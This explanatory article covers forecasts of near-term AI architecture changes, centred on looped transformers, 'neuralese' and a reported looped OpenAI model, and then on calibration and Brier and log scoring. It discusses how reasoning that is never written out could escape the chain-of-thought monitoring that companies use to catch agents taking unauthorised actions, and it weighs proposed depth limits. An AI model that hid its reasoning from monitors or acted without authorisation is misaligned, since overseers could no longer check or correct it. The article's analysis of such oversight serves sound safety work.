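# Forecasting near-term advances in AI architecture: how the percentages are set and how reliable they are

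## What a feasibility percentage says

A feasibility percentage is a forecaster's stated probability that a particular technical event in artificial intelligence, called a milestone, will happen by a particular date. For example, a forecaster might give a 40% chance that a leading company will release a model with a new internal design before the end of next year, or an 80% chance that an AI agent will manage a given office task by June. Most such forecasts concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

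Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of blocks. Inside each block, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second calculation transforms the result. After the last block, the model predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and runs again. The adjustable numbers inside the blocks are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size usually means how many it has.

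Current models also write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* gives the example of a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. It writes down 5 and 5, gets 25 for the product, and moves on to 3 and 7. Each extra token requires another run through the stack, so writing the steps out lets the model record intermediate results and do more computation. People can also read the text, and companies monitor it to catch agents taking unauthorised actions.

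Models learn to reason this way largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the grader can be a program that checks the answer. For operating a computer, Raschka describes a loop in which the model receives a task and a screenshot and outputs clicks and keystrokes. Software carries these out and returns a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the task succeeds or fails, which determines the reward.

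A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On ARC-AGI-3, a mix of logic puzzles and tests of generalisation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9%.

### Three kinds of milestone

Forecasters ask about architecture changes, new reward methods and agent capabilities, some of which are easier for outsiders to detect than others.

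A change of architecture alters the network itself. A widely debated example in 2026 was the looped transformer, also called recurrent depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July of that year, has 22 blocks and sends every token through them twice, so it does 44 blocks' worth of computing with the weights of 22. Anyone can verify this because the weights are public. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer's disclosures or a leak.

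A new reward method changes how training grades the model's output, and it can be even harder to detect because it is part of the training process, not the finished network. The obvious past example is training models to form useful chains of thought. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company saw its first convincing results in mid-2023, in an internal project named RLSlow. It released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

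An agent capability is something a model can get done, such as completing, in half of its attempts, a software task that takes a skilled person five hours. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that the evaluation group METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was just below that level. Outsiders with access to a model can run such a test, but the result depends on the tasks, the required success rate and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Raschka suspects that some tests underrate Astra because they use a shared harness.

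### Four events called "feasible"

If someone had asked in 2023 how likely looped transformers were to prove feasible by the end of 2026, at least four different events could have counted as showing feasibility.

In the weakest sense, a technique is feasible if it works in a paper. For looping, that was already settled in 2018, when the Universal Transformer paper looped a single block. More recently, Bai (2026), in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, trained looped models of up to 3 billion parameters. The largest beat OLMo3, a conventional design, by 2.1 percentage points in average accuracy on ten tasks.

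Small experiments can mislead about whether a design will work at frontier scale, in models as large as the best commercial ones. Raschka recounts a 2025 paper on a looped design called Mixture-of-Recursions, in which the ordinary transformer performed better at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped version caught up and often led at larger sizes. SMELT, a September 2026 study, went up to 54 billion parameters and estimated that looping saves between 6.8% and 18% of training compute for the same quality. That saving is real but modest, and the models tested were still well below the size of the largest ones.

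Little public evidence exists above that size. The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, a looped model with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November 2026. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) found that the only controlled comparison in the release came from a 30-billion-parameter model. Looping raised that model's score on a mathematics competition benchmark from 19.17 to 30.42, though the looped version also received about ten percent more training compute. For GLM-5.4 itself, the release included a chart of wins against its predecessor but did not specify the task set or judging method. Developers also disagree about whether to convert an existing model or train a looped one from scratch. Z.ai converted an existing model because looped models trained from scratch had tended to fall behind, but the Nanbeige team reported that training from scratch worked better.

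GLM-5.4 nonetheless shipped in a sense, because customers could use it through Z.ai's chat and coding subscription, although Z.ai had yet to release the weights and the regular API. Three days earlier, Thinking Machines Lab had announced Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes both announcements. A question about shipping therefore has to specify which kinds of company, model sizes and forms of access count. Without those limits, the small Nanbeige had already settled the question by July.

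A percentage on shipping also includes a guess about how people will weigh objections to a technique, because a laboratory may decline to use something that works. One objection to looping was that more of the model's computation happens where no one can read it. When reports appeared that OpenAI had used looping in Astra, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the reports were true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, Fortune).

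The last event is that the public learns what shipped. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* broke the story about two days before Astra's release; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. Pachocki replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised architectural details later. Raschka points out that this fits looping but would equally fit a model with twice as many ordinary blocks, and he treated the story as highly likely but unconfirmed. Yet Kahn wrote that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the extent of the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which reads like an admission that Astra uses it. The outcome of a bet that a leading American laboratory would ship a looped transformer by the end of September could therefore still have been in dispute in October.

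The four events can have very different probabilities. In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a new architecture a 90% chance of working in a paper by some date, 60% of working at frontier scale if it works in a paper, 50% of shipping if it works at scale, and 70% of becoming public knowledge if it ships, all by the same date. Multiplying these gives overall probabilities of 90%, 54%, 27% and 19%. Any of the four could answer "how feasible is it?", so a reader can't interpret the answer without knowing which event the forecaster had in mind. The date matters as much, since a steady 3% chance per month comes to about 31% over one year and 67% over three.

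Real forecasts show the same effect on a larger scale. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it reaches widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. They suggest that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

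### What 70% claims, and what can count against it

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening by a certain date is expressing their own uncertainty, given what they know and assume. This is called subjective probability, and it can't be checked directly. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter illustrates this with weather forecasts. Anyone can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but no instrument measures the probability of rain. Some subjective probabilities are still better than others. Spiegelhalter gives the example of someone who is 99.9% sure they can fly off a roof, and trying it would show that they judge probability badly.

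A feasibility percentage reflects the forecaster's ignorance as well as chance. When Spiegelhalter flips a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks for the probability of heads, people still say a half, although the outcome is already settled. Forecasts about AI laboratories are often like this. In late 2023, an outsider might have put 30% on some company finding a way to train reasoning models at scale within a year, when Pachocki and his colleagues already felt confident about it.

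Forecasters should be judged on their record over many forecasts. Under Spiegelhalter's favoured definition, a 70% forecast means that the event is expected to happen on 70% of the occasions when that forecaster says 70%. Calibration is how closely this holds, at 70% and at every other level. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events fail three times in ten, so one failure is unremarkable, and one success would also be expected by someone who had said 60% or 90%. A single failure is still slight evidence for a lower number, since it is about 1.7 times as likely if 50% was the better forecast as if 70% was (0.5 against 0.3).

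Ten outcomes are also weak evidence of whether a forecaster is calibrated. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance, five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can look overconfident. Extreme forecasts are riskier, because if an event given a 99% chance does not happen, either the forecast was wrong or a one-in-a-hundred accident occurred. Calibration is also only part of skill, since a person can achieve it by giving every question the historical average. Some scoring formulas reward both calibration and sharper forecasts.

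### Who publishes the numbers

Some of the numbers come from surveys of thousands of AI researchers, and others from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into one, while Manifold runs a prediction market in which the price serves as the probability. Laboratory staff also make forecasts, often without a percentage. Anthropic, for example, told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". Other forecasts are scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, in which a team around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes one possible course of events in detail.

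Most of this literature is informal. Sarma and colleagues found it mainly on blogs, discussion forums and forecasting platforms, with few of the checks that a journal would apply. Language models drafted most of the prose in their review. The researchers directed and checked the drafting, and they say that their work is not a systematic review. It is more useful for learning who forecasts what than for judging how well they forecast.

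The most informal forecasts barely count as forecasts. The forum post *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have* lists continual learning (lasting improvement after deployment) and neuralese (reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of text). Forecasters define neuralese in conflicting ways. The post gives no dates or probabilities, and no test that would show the list to be wrong. One commenter objected that "will have" treats neuralese as inevitable, when laboratories could agree to ban it.

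Vague words can mislead readers even when the forecaster has a number in mind. In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers gave the planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but this appeared as "a fair chance" in the report he received. British intelligence analysts now use a scale on which "likely" means 55% to 75%. Writers on AI have no such scale, so when Raschka calls looping in Astra "highly likely", readers can't tell whether that means 80% or 97%.

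Sarma and colleagues argue in their review that even careful forecasters' good records may not carry over from short-term, well-specified questions, on which Metaculus and similar platforms are well calibrated, to vague or distant ones. Their evidence is a tournament on existential risk, in which superforecasters (generalists with proven accuracy on short-term questions) and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate. This evidence seems rather indirect to me.

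The disagreement does not show which group was wrong, and neither group's forecasts have yet been tested against outcomes. This lack of feedback is a stronger reason for doubt than the disagreement. Someone who answers hundreds of questions a year about elections and prices soon learns how often events they give a 70% chance actually happen, but nobody has had that practice with AGI. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Forecasters may have responded sensibly to strong new evidence, or the first estimate may have been poor, and a good record on short-term questions is not enough to determine which.

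Milestones in architecture and training fall between these extremes. The question of whether Z.ai will publish the weights of GLM-5.4 by the end of March 2027 is near-term and easy to check, so a platform's past calibration is a fair guide to how far to trust its forecast. The same record lends very little support to a forecast of whether models will mostly think in neuralese by 2035, because that question is vague and distant. A near date does not help if the wording is loose. Astra came out within days of the first report about its design, but whether it counted as a looped transformer still depended on what one accepted as confirmation.

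## Wording the question: will models reason outside text?

The argument over Astra also called older forecasts into question. Since 2025, people had been giving dates and probabilities for models reasoning in neuralese without agreeing on what the word meant. The forum post *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* credits *AI 2027* with starting most of the technical discussion. In that scenario, which Kokotajlo's team released in April 2025, a fictional company gives its models "neuralese recurrence" in March 2027.

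An ordinary transformer sends only the token it has just chosen from its last layer back to its first. Attention lets later tokens use intermediate results from earlier ones, but it never moves a result to a lower layer, so a long line of reasoning has to pass through words repeatedly. Neuralese recurrence removes this bottleneck by also sending the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, back to the first layer. In 2024, Meta researchers tested a version called Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), in which the last internal state becomes the next input with no word in between.

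### Forecasts that agree too well

Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) opened in June 2025. By August, 13 forecasters had a median date of 19 June 2027. They put a quarter of the probability before 18 September 2026 and another quarter after 11 September 2028, including about 10% after the start of 2030. By mid-November, the question had 49 forecasters and the estimate had moved later, to 1 December 2027.

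Manifold hosted several versions of the question. One, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* (SotA means state of the art), runs to the end of 2030 and requires a model that millions of people use. It stood at 86% with 20 traders in November 2025 and 70% with 22 traders at the start of February 2026.

Two other markets shared a stricter technical definition but differed in how many models had to meet it. Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* gave 38% for 1 January 2027, with seven traders in December 2025. Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* gave 34% for the same date and 50% for 1 July 2027, with one trader in October and two in December. Manifold's market on latent-space reasoning (latent space is another name for a model's internal numbers) used a much looser definition but counted only the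 best model. It gave 39% for 1 January 2027, with 16 traders in April 2026.

These events are very different, yet the forecasts for 1 January 2027 were 34%, 38% and 39%. The Metaculus distribution of August 2025 implies about 35%, interpolating linearly between its 25% point and its median. Thin trading must explain part of the similarity. At the end of October 2025, the market on all leading models stood at 34% and the market on at least one stood at 28%, which is inconsistent because the first event can't happen without the second. People also seem to have reacted to the word "neuralese" and only skimmed the resolution criteria.

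### How a looped transformer works

The easiest example to follow is Nanbeige4.2-3B, the small model that runs its 22 blocks twice before choosing each token. An ordinary transformer would predict the next token after the first pass, but Nanbeige feeds the lists of numbers from block 22 back into block 1. Steps 23 to 44 of the computation therefore reuse the weights of blocks 1 to 22.

Reusing the weights saves memory but, as Raschka explains, it saves no computation compared with a model of 44 separate blocks. It also doesn't shrink the cache, the store of intermediate results that attention looks up, because each pass needs its own entries. The Nanbeige team tried letting both passes share one cache, which halved its size but made the model worse. They also tried more than two passes, but the gains were too small to justify slower and less stable training.

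Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a looped model with an adjustable number of passes. It has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight blocks, of which two run once at the start, four form the loop, and two run once at the end. The loop receives the output of the first two blocks on every pass, so the original input stays available. The number of loops varied at random during training, which prepares the model for different settings later. Users can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops, and at 64 each token goes through 260 blocks' worth of computation (2 + 4 × 64 + 2). By Raschka's account, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off after about eight loops, while scores on mathematics and programming tests kept improving.

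Neither model is a recurrent network in the older sense. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each token to the next. After a thousand tokens, that state has been updated a thousand times without having to be converted into words. In a looped transformer, the repetition happens while the model processes a single token. The loops end once the model has chosen the token, and processing for the next token starts again at the first layer. The longest unreadable stretch of computation therefore depends on the number of loops, not the length of the text.

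That also means a looped model can still write out its reasoning, using more computation for each word. Kahn went too far in describing the final answer as a looped model's only readable output.

*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a possible exception to the limit on depth. Suppose the passes share a cache, as in Nanbeige's failed experiment, and the first pass over a new token can read what the last pass stored for an earlier one. Information could then move back down the stack, and an unreadable chain of computation could continue from token to token. Two models with the same number of loops could therefore be classified differently under the same definition because they store their intermediate results differently.

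### What OpenAI said about Astra

The Information's report likened Astra's design to Geiping's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the following day. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which the post's author guessed meant three or four loops. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that comparing Astra with GPT-4 may understate the increase in depth. OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

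Pachocki also gave the depth at which Astra runs, which may not be the greatest depth it could run at. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the statement would still be true of a model with a depth "dial" currently set low. Huginn has such a dial, but Nanbeige doesn't. For some of the markets, whether a model has a dial matters more than how many loops it runs.

In the days around the release, OpenAI did not clarify whether Astra loops. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that Pachocki called the reporting confused but did not deny that the model uses recurrent depth. His essay of 6 September does not mention looping. Redwood Research, writing after the release, still attributed the story to "some reporting". The closest thing to confirmation is still a paraphrased remark about limited looping in Kahn's article. Someone settling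 a bet would have good evidence that Astra loops, but no published design to check.

### Astra under five definitions

The table assumes that the report was correct, that Astra loops, and that its passes do not share a cache in the way described above.

| What counts as reasoning outside text | Source of the definition | If Astra has a small, fixed number of loops | If the number can be turned up at will |
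|---|---|---|---|
| An internal state passes from one token to the next without becoming a word | *AI 2027* | No | No |
| The same weights process an internal state again before any word appears | Manifold, latent-space market | Yes | Yes |
| A state can go through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" with no discrete step | Manifold, markets on one and on all leading models | Probably not | Yes |
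| More than 100,000 operations in a row without readable words | Fabien Roger | No | Not at the depth Pachocki described |
| Humans cannot follow the thinking | Manifold, 2030 market | Probably not | Probably not |

The latent-space market is the simplest case. Its rules don't count computation within a single pass, which all models do, but they do count any model that reuses its weights on an internal state at least once without writing a word. In November 2025 a trader asked whether Geiping's design would count, and the market's creator, after "a quick glance", thought so. On that reading, even Nanbeige's second pass would qualify if Nanbeige were the best model in the world. Astra is a plausible candidate for best model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one of the benchmarks the creator planned to use.

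The stricter Manifold definition is harder to apply because its parts can give different answers for the same model. A network that always loops three times does not allow "an arbitrary number" of passes. But the definition's examples of qualifying models include one that writes tokens while also feeding continuous activations back into earlier layers, which is a fair description of any looped transformer. A model with an adjustable number of loops would qualify even if OpenAI never increased the number, because the rule concerns what the architecture allows. Astra alone could settle only the market on whether at least one leading model qualifies. The market on all leading models would require looping, or something like it, in each of the three to five best.

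Some made-up numbers show how much the wording can change the probability. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that Astra loops, and gives an 80% chance that the creator of the latent-space market will accept the evidence. Then the probability that Astra alone settles that market is 72%. The market on at least one leading model requires that Astra loops, that its loop count is adjustable (say 40%), and that OpenAI reveals this before the deadline (say 50%), which gives 18%. Under the definition in *AI 2027*, the same news is at most a hint about where companies are heading.

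#### How many steps are too many?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a limit based on depth. Under his definition, a model relies primarily on text if it never performs more than 100,000 consecutive operations without passing the information through words that make sense to at least some human readers. Roger estimated that a single pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, takes about 400 consecutive operations, so GPT-3 would need 250 loops to reach the limit. Astra is far below this limit. Even if GPT-4 took ten times as many operations per pass as GPT-3, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would take 8,000 per pass.

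A limit like this also needs a unit. Redwood Research measures depth in a way that counts many more steps. It breaks the computation down into operations on two numbers at a time and finds the longest path that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, this comes to roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

where width is the number of values in the internal state and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add numbers in pairs at the same time, so adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens, which gives 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Looping the whole stack multiplies this by the number of loops. In these units GPT-3 would pass 100,000 on its 13th loop, not its 250th. A forecast that uses Roger's number with Redwood Research's method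 is a forecast of a different event.

Redwood Research's measure also has a known flaw. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an unusually high score because of a small normalising calculation that takes many steps in a row but involves only 16 numbers at a time and uses nothing the model has learned. Redwood Research concedes that such a calculation can't carry dangerous thinking and shouldn't count, so people using the formula still have to judge which calculations to include.

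Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects to any generous limit. He had been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the study of how much computation a given depth allows, whether you can infer much about what a model can't do from a cap on its depth. They agreed that this works only if the cap is very low. Irving calls a cap in the hundreds, which *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes to mean layers, a "fake bound". A model could stay within Roger's limit and still do a great deal of reasoning between one word and the next.

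The post cites some experimental support for this, from work on how long a task models can complete without writing out any reasoning. The results suggest that about 1.3 times as many layers doubles that length. If that figure is right, twice as many layers would multiply it by about six. The post's author, who worked on those experiments, has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than extra layers, because loops reuse the same weights. But Irving's argument does not depend on that exact figure. If modest increases in depth bring large gains, Roger's limit comes far too late to mark where unreadable reasoning becomes important.

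*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* favors asking whether a model feeds unreadable states back into itself, yes or no, over limiting its depth. Many technical people prefer a depth limit because they see no reason why a 128-layer model looped eight times should be harder to monitor than a model with 1,024 layers. The post does not dispute this, but objects that the number of layers in frontier models is secret and that companies and safety researchers do not appear to have agreed on a limit. It argues that "a speed limit without a number isn't a limit at all." It considers the yes-or-no question closest to what *AI 2027* had in mind.

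The yes-or-no version of the forecasting question is easier to resolve, because a single leaked fact can settle it, but it treats two loops the same as two thousand. Its wording should also specify whether loops within a token count or only states passed between tokens, because Astra falls between the two.

#### When nobody can follow the thinking

The market for 2030 resolves yes if humans can't follow the thinking process, regardless of how the model is engineered. Astra still writes out its reasoning in words, so a yes would be hard to justify on present evidence, although Raschka notes that OpenAI's own system card describes shorter and less informative reasoning than in the previous model. The creator would probably count a model whose internal representations were never intelligible to humans as a yes. Read literally, this covers every transformer ever built, since the numbers passing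 between blocks have never been readable. The creator can't have meant that, and agreed with a trader who called the boundary fuzzy.

The definitions also differ on models that do not loop. If training gradually turned a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the 2030 market would probably resolve yes. The stricter Manifold markets would not, because their rules exempt anything that passes through tokens, understandable or not. Redwood Research would not count the gibberish as extra depth either. If a company instead added thousands of new symbols with no human meaning and trained the model to reason in them, Redwood Research would count that as unreadable, and presumably so would Roger. The stricter Manifold markets would still not resolve yes, because the symbols are discrete.

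### Will companies go further?

What a forecaster should expect next depends on whether a few loops are the beginning of something or a modest improvement that stops there.

The original argument for reasoning outside text is that words are a poor medium for some kinds of thought. According to the Coconut paper, most words in a chain of thought keep the text coherent, while a few require difficult planning. An internal state can also keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written sentence commits to one. Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that need a lot of backtracking, and used fewer steps. This was a research result on selected tasks, though, and a newer attempt had mixed results. The Full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, passes the final internal state to the next token alongside the chosen word. Raschka reports that in a model with 1 billion parameters,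 it shortened the written reasoning on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

Saving computing power is a more immediate motive. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less of it. The SMELT study estimated a much smaller saving, but its estimate is a better guide for a company because it compared models with roughly equal computation per token, size and cache. Kahn also mentions that reasoning hidden inside the network is harder for competitors to copy by training on a model's output. That is an attraction when American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing this. But OpenAI has hidden most of its models' written reasoning from users since o1, so it may gain little extra protection.

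An ordinary transformer learns quickly from existing text because it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. If each token needs the final state of the one before, training has to go through the passage in order, which is slow. In reinforcement learning the model has to produce its attempts token by token anyway, so this disadvantage shrinks as companies devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* suggests that this shift may explain why looping arrived when it did. The argument seems to fit designs that carry state from one token to the next, such as Coconut, better than looping within a token, which still allows all the tokens to be processed together during training.

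The evidence against deep looping comes mostly from existing looped models. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops, but ByteDance's Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. The much larger GLM-5.4 also runs its middle layers only twice. In one set of small experiments, plain looped models got worse somewhere between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a stabilised version could train with twelve. Most of these figures come from a literature summary that Anthropic's Fable model wrote for the post's author, who had not read most of the papers, but they agree with what the Nanbeige team found. None of this rules out deep looping in the largest models, but a forecast that expects it would need a positive result to support it.

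Looping also doesn't provide every benefit of a larger model. Raschka describes a 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested memory and reasoning separately. Running the same blocks again improved the model's results on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information it could store, so a company that wants a model to know more still has to make it bigger.

The forecast also depends on whether companies choose to let models reason outside text. OpenAI relies heavily on being able to read its models' reasoning, which gives it a motive to limit the looping. Kokotajlo answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Redwood Research wants companies to publish the depth of their models. If companies widely adopted either idea, deep recurrence would be less likely, and questions about it would be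 much easier to settle.

Ordinary growth is unlikely to carry models past a generous limit any time soon. Redwood Research estimates that depth in the usual kind of transformer rises by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, the deepest open model it measured, at about 17,000 in its units, would take almost nine years to reach 100,000. A model like Coconut would reach it immediately, because 1,000 silent steps multiply the depth by 1,000. A forecast about Roger's limit is therefore mostly a forecast about whether some company will abandon the written chain of thought or run a very large number of loops. Nothing in the Astra story makes either imminent. But a forecaster who, after September 2026, still gave a 39% chance of a leading model using a handful of loops would be ignoring the news.

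### Where the questions stand

The most recent price above is from April 2026, five months before Astra, so none of the prices reflects the most relevant model. The latent-space market resolves yes for every later date as soon as the best reasoning model qualifies. If its creator believes the reports about Astra and ranks it first, the entry for 1 January 2027 has been a yes since September. The next deadline for the stricter markets is also 1 January, less than four weeks away, and their outcome depends on whether Astra's loop count is fixed. The 2030 market's question comes from the writer Scott Alexander's list of takeaways from *AI 2027*, and the market's creator plans to defer to Alexander if he ever rules on what it means.

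Whether the Metaculus forecast looks poor or sensible also depends on what counts as "neuralese recurrence". If Astra counts, the event happened at the start of September 2026, and in August 2025 forecasters had given slightly less than a 25% chance of it happening by then. When they later moved their date from June to December 2027, they moved it further from the actual date. If only a state carried from token to token counts, Astra does not qualify, the question is still open, and December 2027 may prove too early.

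## Scoring the forecasts

When a question resolves, anyone can calculate the forecast's error by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. Under the most common scoring rule, the Metaculus forecast of just under 25% for neuralese recurrence by September 2026 receives a penalty of about 0.56 if Astra counts and 0.06 if it doesn't.

### Two rules that reward honesty

The rule behind those figures is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

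Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score, from 1952, depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better here too. Both rules are "strictly proper", as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the term, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating exactly what they believe.

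For the Brier score, the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, but states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p equals q. The expected log score, −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p equals q.

Some plausible alternatives fail this test. Suppose the penalty were the gap between p and y, without squaring. Someone who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would lower the expected penalty. With the Brier score, the expected penalties are 0.21 and 0.30. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% also fails, because it treats 51% and 99% the same. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*,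 accept such accuracy figures only as a sanity check.

The two proper rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the log penalty rises to 6.9, and at 0% the log penalty is infinite. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, found an example in solar flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a respectable Brier score of 0.184 but an infinite log score, because an event happened that it had given a 0% chance. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score because it makes such a mistake "an unforgivable sin".

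The log score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If an event's true probability is 70%, forecasts of 60% and 80% have the same expected Brier score, but 60% has the better expected log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the log score favors the less confident of any two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions.

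Errors in resolving questions complicate the scoring of forecasts near 0% or 100%. Paleka reported in earlier work that an automatic system for resolving questions got 1% to 5% of them wrong. If 3% of answers are wrong, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of an event should expect the official answer to be yes only about 97% of the time, and will get a better log score on average by saying 97%. On questions like the Astra ones, a 99% forecast is partly a prediction that the judge will resolve the question correctly.

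### Ten forecasts at 80%

Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six happen. Each of the six adds 0.04 to the total penalty, and each of the other four adds 0.64. The total is 2.8, so the Brier score, which is the average penalty, is 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

The log score gives the same ranking, at 0.78 against 0.69. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) offers an intuitive way to read it. If the events are independent, the product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to what happened is the probability they assigned to the whole set of outcomes. Here that is 0.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.04%. Someone who said 50% throughout gave them about 0.1%, more than twice as much.

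The total doesn't show what went wrong, but it can be split into three parts, following work by Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared difference between the stated probability and how often the events happened, with forecasts grouped by stated probability. Here every forecast was 80% and 60% of the events happened, so miscalibration is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated more likely events from less likely ones, using the squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is 0 here because there is only one group. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and since 60% of them happened, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The three parts give 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.28.

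Removing the overconfidence would improve this forecaster's score only to 0.24. A better forecaster might have given 80% to five of the same ten events, four of which happened, and 40% to the other five, two of which happened. That forecaster would have no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.04, for a score of 0.20.

Better discrimination can outweigh worse calibration, as it did among the solar flare forecasts. The Korean forecast was well calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.007, but its discrimination was only 0.035. The Royal Observatory of Belgium's forecast was twice as miscalibrated, at 0.014, but had the better Brier score because its discrimination was 0.053. Paleka and colleagues give a more extreme example of 100 questions, each on whether a different cardinal will become pope. Giving every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A forecaster who gives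 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

Those two scores are tiny because 99 of the 100 answers were no. Someone who knows only an event's base rate, b, can expect a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for even chances and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. A person who forecasts mostly long shots, such as the replacement of the transformer by next spring, will therefore have a better average score than an equally skilled person who forecasts close calls. Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions, or after subtracting the score expected from forecasting the base rate.

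### How little a short record proves

If six out of ten forecasts made at 80% come true, that is only mild evidence of overconfidence. If the events were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer happen about 12% of the time. Exactly six would be nearly three times as likely with true probabilities of 60% as with 80%. Ten is a realistic number of forecasts, since the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's list for the end of 2026 has ten. The same proportion from 40 forecasts would be much stronger evidence, because a calibrated forecaster would see 24 or fewer come true only about 0.3% of the time.

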